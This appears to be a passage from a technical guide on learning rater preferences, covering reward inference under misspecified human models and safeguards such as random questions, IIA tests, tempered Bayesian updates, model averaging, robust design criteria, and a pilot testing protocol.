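No rater model is exactly right, so developers need to know how much a small error matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when a system learns a reward from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward parameters. The squared distance between the inferred and true parameters can be more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Real biases are unlikely to fall on exactly those actions, and the construction requires continuous actions, so it doesn't carry over directly to picks from a short list.

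Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c. In that case,

average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the divergence compares the person's behaviour with the model's prediction for someone with the same true reward. Halving the divergence then halves the limit on the squared error. In experiments with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people, small modelling errors did not lead to large errors in the reward.

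The three-answer example doesn't contradict this, because its modelling error is large. With the correct weights on detail and brevity, the model is wrong by 1.66 nats on the question the system keeps asking. The guarantee also depends on c. For logistic picks, the curvature comes from differences in features between the outputs in a set, so c is zero if the outputs within each set never differ in some feature. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the system keeps asking about similar outputs.

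Biased people aren't always harder to learn from. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew which bias a simulated person had with robots that assumed ordinary logistic choice. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the biases did. For example, one simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and went for a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A robot that assumed logistic choice inferred that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more than the nearby one.

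### Random questions

The simplest safeguard is to ask some questions about random sets and compare the answers with the system's predictions. In the example, a system that assigns a 98% probability to the rater wanting detail gives the short answer a 3% chance of beating the long one. The rater actually picks the short answer 98% of the time, so one or two such questions would expose the mistake. Smaller errors take more questions to detect. If the predicted rate is 70% and the true rate is 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 170 answers. If one question in ten is random, the system has to ask about 11 questions to include ten that it selected.

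Random questions are much less effective if the system uses the answers only to update its belief. Once the example system has settled on "wants detail", that type remains the best fit until random questions make up about 24% of the total. Between 24% and 50%, "balanced" fits best, and the system recommends the condescending answer, which is even worse. The system starts choosing to show the short answer only above 50%.

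Timing makes a big difference, though. If the first question compares the long answer with the short one, the rater almost always picks the short one, and the system then makes the right recommendation. Random questions should therefore come first, before the belief has narrowed, and developers should look at the later ones separately.

### The same pair in different sets

Developers can test IIA by showing two outputs both as a pair and in a larger set, and checking whether the odds between them change. Hausman and McFadden's test applies this logic to a whole model by fitting it with and without one of the options and checking whether the estimates agree. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reports that, in simulations, tests of this kind often rejected IIA when it was true, even with very large samples,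 and often failed to reject it when it was false.

Seshadri and Ugander show that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. To detect any possible violation, a test needs a number of answers at least proportional to √d, where d is the sum of the sizes of all the sets in which a violation could occur. If a violation could occur in any set, going from 10 outputs to 30 multiplies this minimum by about 1,800. The minimum is far lower if developers test only a few pairs and triples chosen in advance, which excludes sets that the system chose in response to earlier answers.

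A narrow test is practical. Suppose A and B are equally popular, and raters treat a copy of A as the same option. Adding the copy halves the odds of the original A against B. Detecting this takes about 165 answers to the pair and 165 to the set of three. Detecting an attraction effect that moves a 50–50 split to 59–41 takes about 490 answers to each.

The test wouldn't find the missing feature in the example, because that rater's picks satisfy IIA exactly. It can also detect a violation when every rater obeys IIA, because differences in taste can make their combined answers violate it, as in Xu and colleagues' reversal. Giving both sets to the same raters helps to show whether individual raters violate IIA or just have different tastes.

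### Learning less from each answer

Tempering weakens every update by raising the choice probability to a power α between 0 and 1:

P(w | x picked from S) ∝ P(w) P(x | S, w)^α.

At α = 0.6, each answer counts as 0.6 of an answer, so the system needs about 67% more answers to reach the same level of confidence. At α = 0.2, it needs five times as many as it would if each answer counted fully.

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) justified the tempered update as the best response to an imagined opponent who changes the true process, within a limited KL divergence, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. In a simulated comparison of two treatments, where results varied more than the model allowed, setting α near 0.1 reduced the error by a third. In a regression with occasional extreme measurements, tempering reduced the error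 by 32% for random designs but by only 4% for optimal ones.

Barlas and colleagues tested tempering on preferences by simulating a person who chose between two baskets of goods ten times. Setting α = 0.6 gave low errors whether or not the model was right. But in the blood-sampling task, α = 0.2 slowed learning when the model was right. When the model was wrong, predictions got worse as data accumulated. The researchers note that few methods exist for choosing α before collecting data.

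Tempering can't correct an omitted feature. With a fixed set of questions, it leaves the best-fitting w unchanged and only makes the system take longer to reach it. In the example, tempering with α = 0.5 increases the share of runs that end with the wrong recommendation from about seven in ten to about nine in ten, because one early pick of the medium answer is no longer enough to get the short one shown.

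### Keeping other models in play

A system can also treat the choice model as unknown. It starts with several candidates, such as a logistic model, a nested logit and a model with an extra feature, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each along with w. This requires little extra data. With four equally likely candidates, the total log loss of the combined prediction exceeds that of the best candidate by at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, however many answers arrive. The computation grows with the number of candidates.

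This works well in the example. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.1 that the rater wants brevity and dislikes condescension, and halves the probability of "wants brevity" to make room. The pair of long and medium answers then has an EUS of 3.1, while either pair that includes the short answer has an EUS of 3.2. The first question therefore includes the short answer, and the system can learn how much the rater likes it. An alternative needs only enough probability to influence which sets the system shows.

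Developers have to think of an alternative model before they can include it. If they don't know what the current model is missing, they can give each output its own unknown bonus or penalty on top of its features. A Gaussian process does something similar, and Sloman and colleagues suggest it as a more flexible model. The system then needs more answers, because it has to learn about each output or group of similar outputs separately. The candidate models must also make different predictions about the sets that raters see, so showing only pairs may not be enough.

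### Worst-case criteria

Robust information criteria change which questions the system asks. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) scores a question by the lowest expected information gain under any starting belief close to the stated one. The paper gives the example of two blood tests that are equally informative if a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition. One almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of the patients who don't have it. The other is wrong 18% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. The value of the first test depends more on the 50% estimate, so a cautious doctor would choose the second.

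This protects only against a wrong starting belief, since Go and Isaac treat the choice model as certain. The criterion of Abdulsamad and colleagues covers errors in both the starting belief and the choice model, but only up to a limit that the developer sets. As that limit grows, the criterion assigns every question a lower value, until eventually no question seems worth asking. Neither method can measure how wrong the model is.

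Minimax regret guards against the worst case over all utility functions still possible, but in its usual form it is the most fragile option. It treats each answer as a fact, so people get no chance to revise an opinion, as Bourdache and colleagues point out. In the example, picking the long answer over the medium one just once rules out both "balanced" and "wants brevity". Regret falls to zero, and the system stops after a single question, having apparently proved that the long answer is best. The method needs no starting belief, but it depends even more heavily on the utility model. It can detect some errors, because if no possible w agrees with all the answers, either the rater made a mistake or the model is wrong.

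### A test that a team could run

None of these safeguards covers every kind of error, so a team should test its system on a pilot group before relying on it. The numbers below apply to independent answers tested at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the stated effect.

1. Write down which decisions the judgements will support. Draw about 170 test questions at random from the prompts and outputs that the system will meet in use, and never use the answers to update the belief. If the system serves individuals, spread these questions over many people, with one or two each.
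2. Assign raters at random to two groups. In one group, the system chooses sets by EUS after a few random questions. In the other, every set is random. Give both groups the same rater model, set size and total rater time.
3. Have both versions predict the answers to the test questions. If both predict badly, the model is probably missing something. If the adaptive version predicts worse than the random one, selection is making the error worse.
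4. Ask new raters to compare the two versions' final recommendations without telling them which is which. About 195 comparisons will detect a 60–40 preference. This step is essential, because a system can predict random questions poorly and still recommend well, or the reverse.
5. Choose a pair of outputs that is likely to cause trouble, such as two answers of which one has a near-copy in the pool. Show it to the same raters alone and with the near-copy, in random order, about 165 times each.
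6. Read the outputs behind the largest prediction errors and look for something they share. Add it to the model as a feature, or give each output its own unknown term.
7. Choose α by checking which value predicts the pilot answers best, using random questions from outside the test set.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new test questions, because the old ones have now influenced the model.

One round of the checks in steps 1, 4 and 5 takes about 700 judgements beyond those the two groups provide. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of $1.30 per human preference pair, these cost about $900, and somewhat more for the sets of three. After launch, the system should still choose about one question in ten at random, and the team should repeat the comparison in step 3 whenever the raters, the prompts or the model that writes the outputs change.
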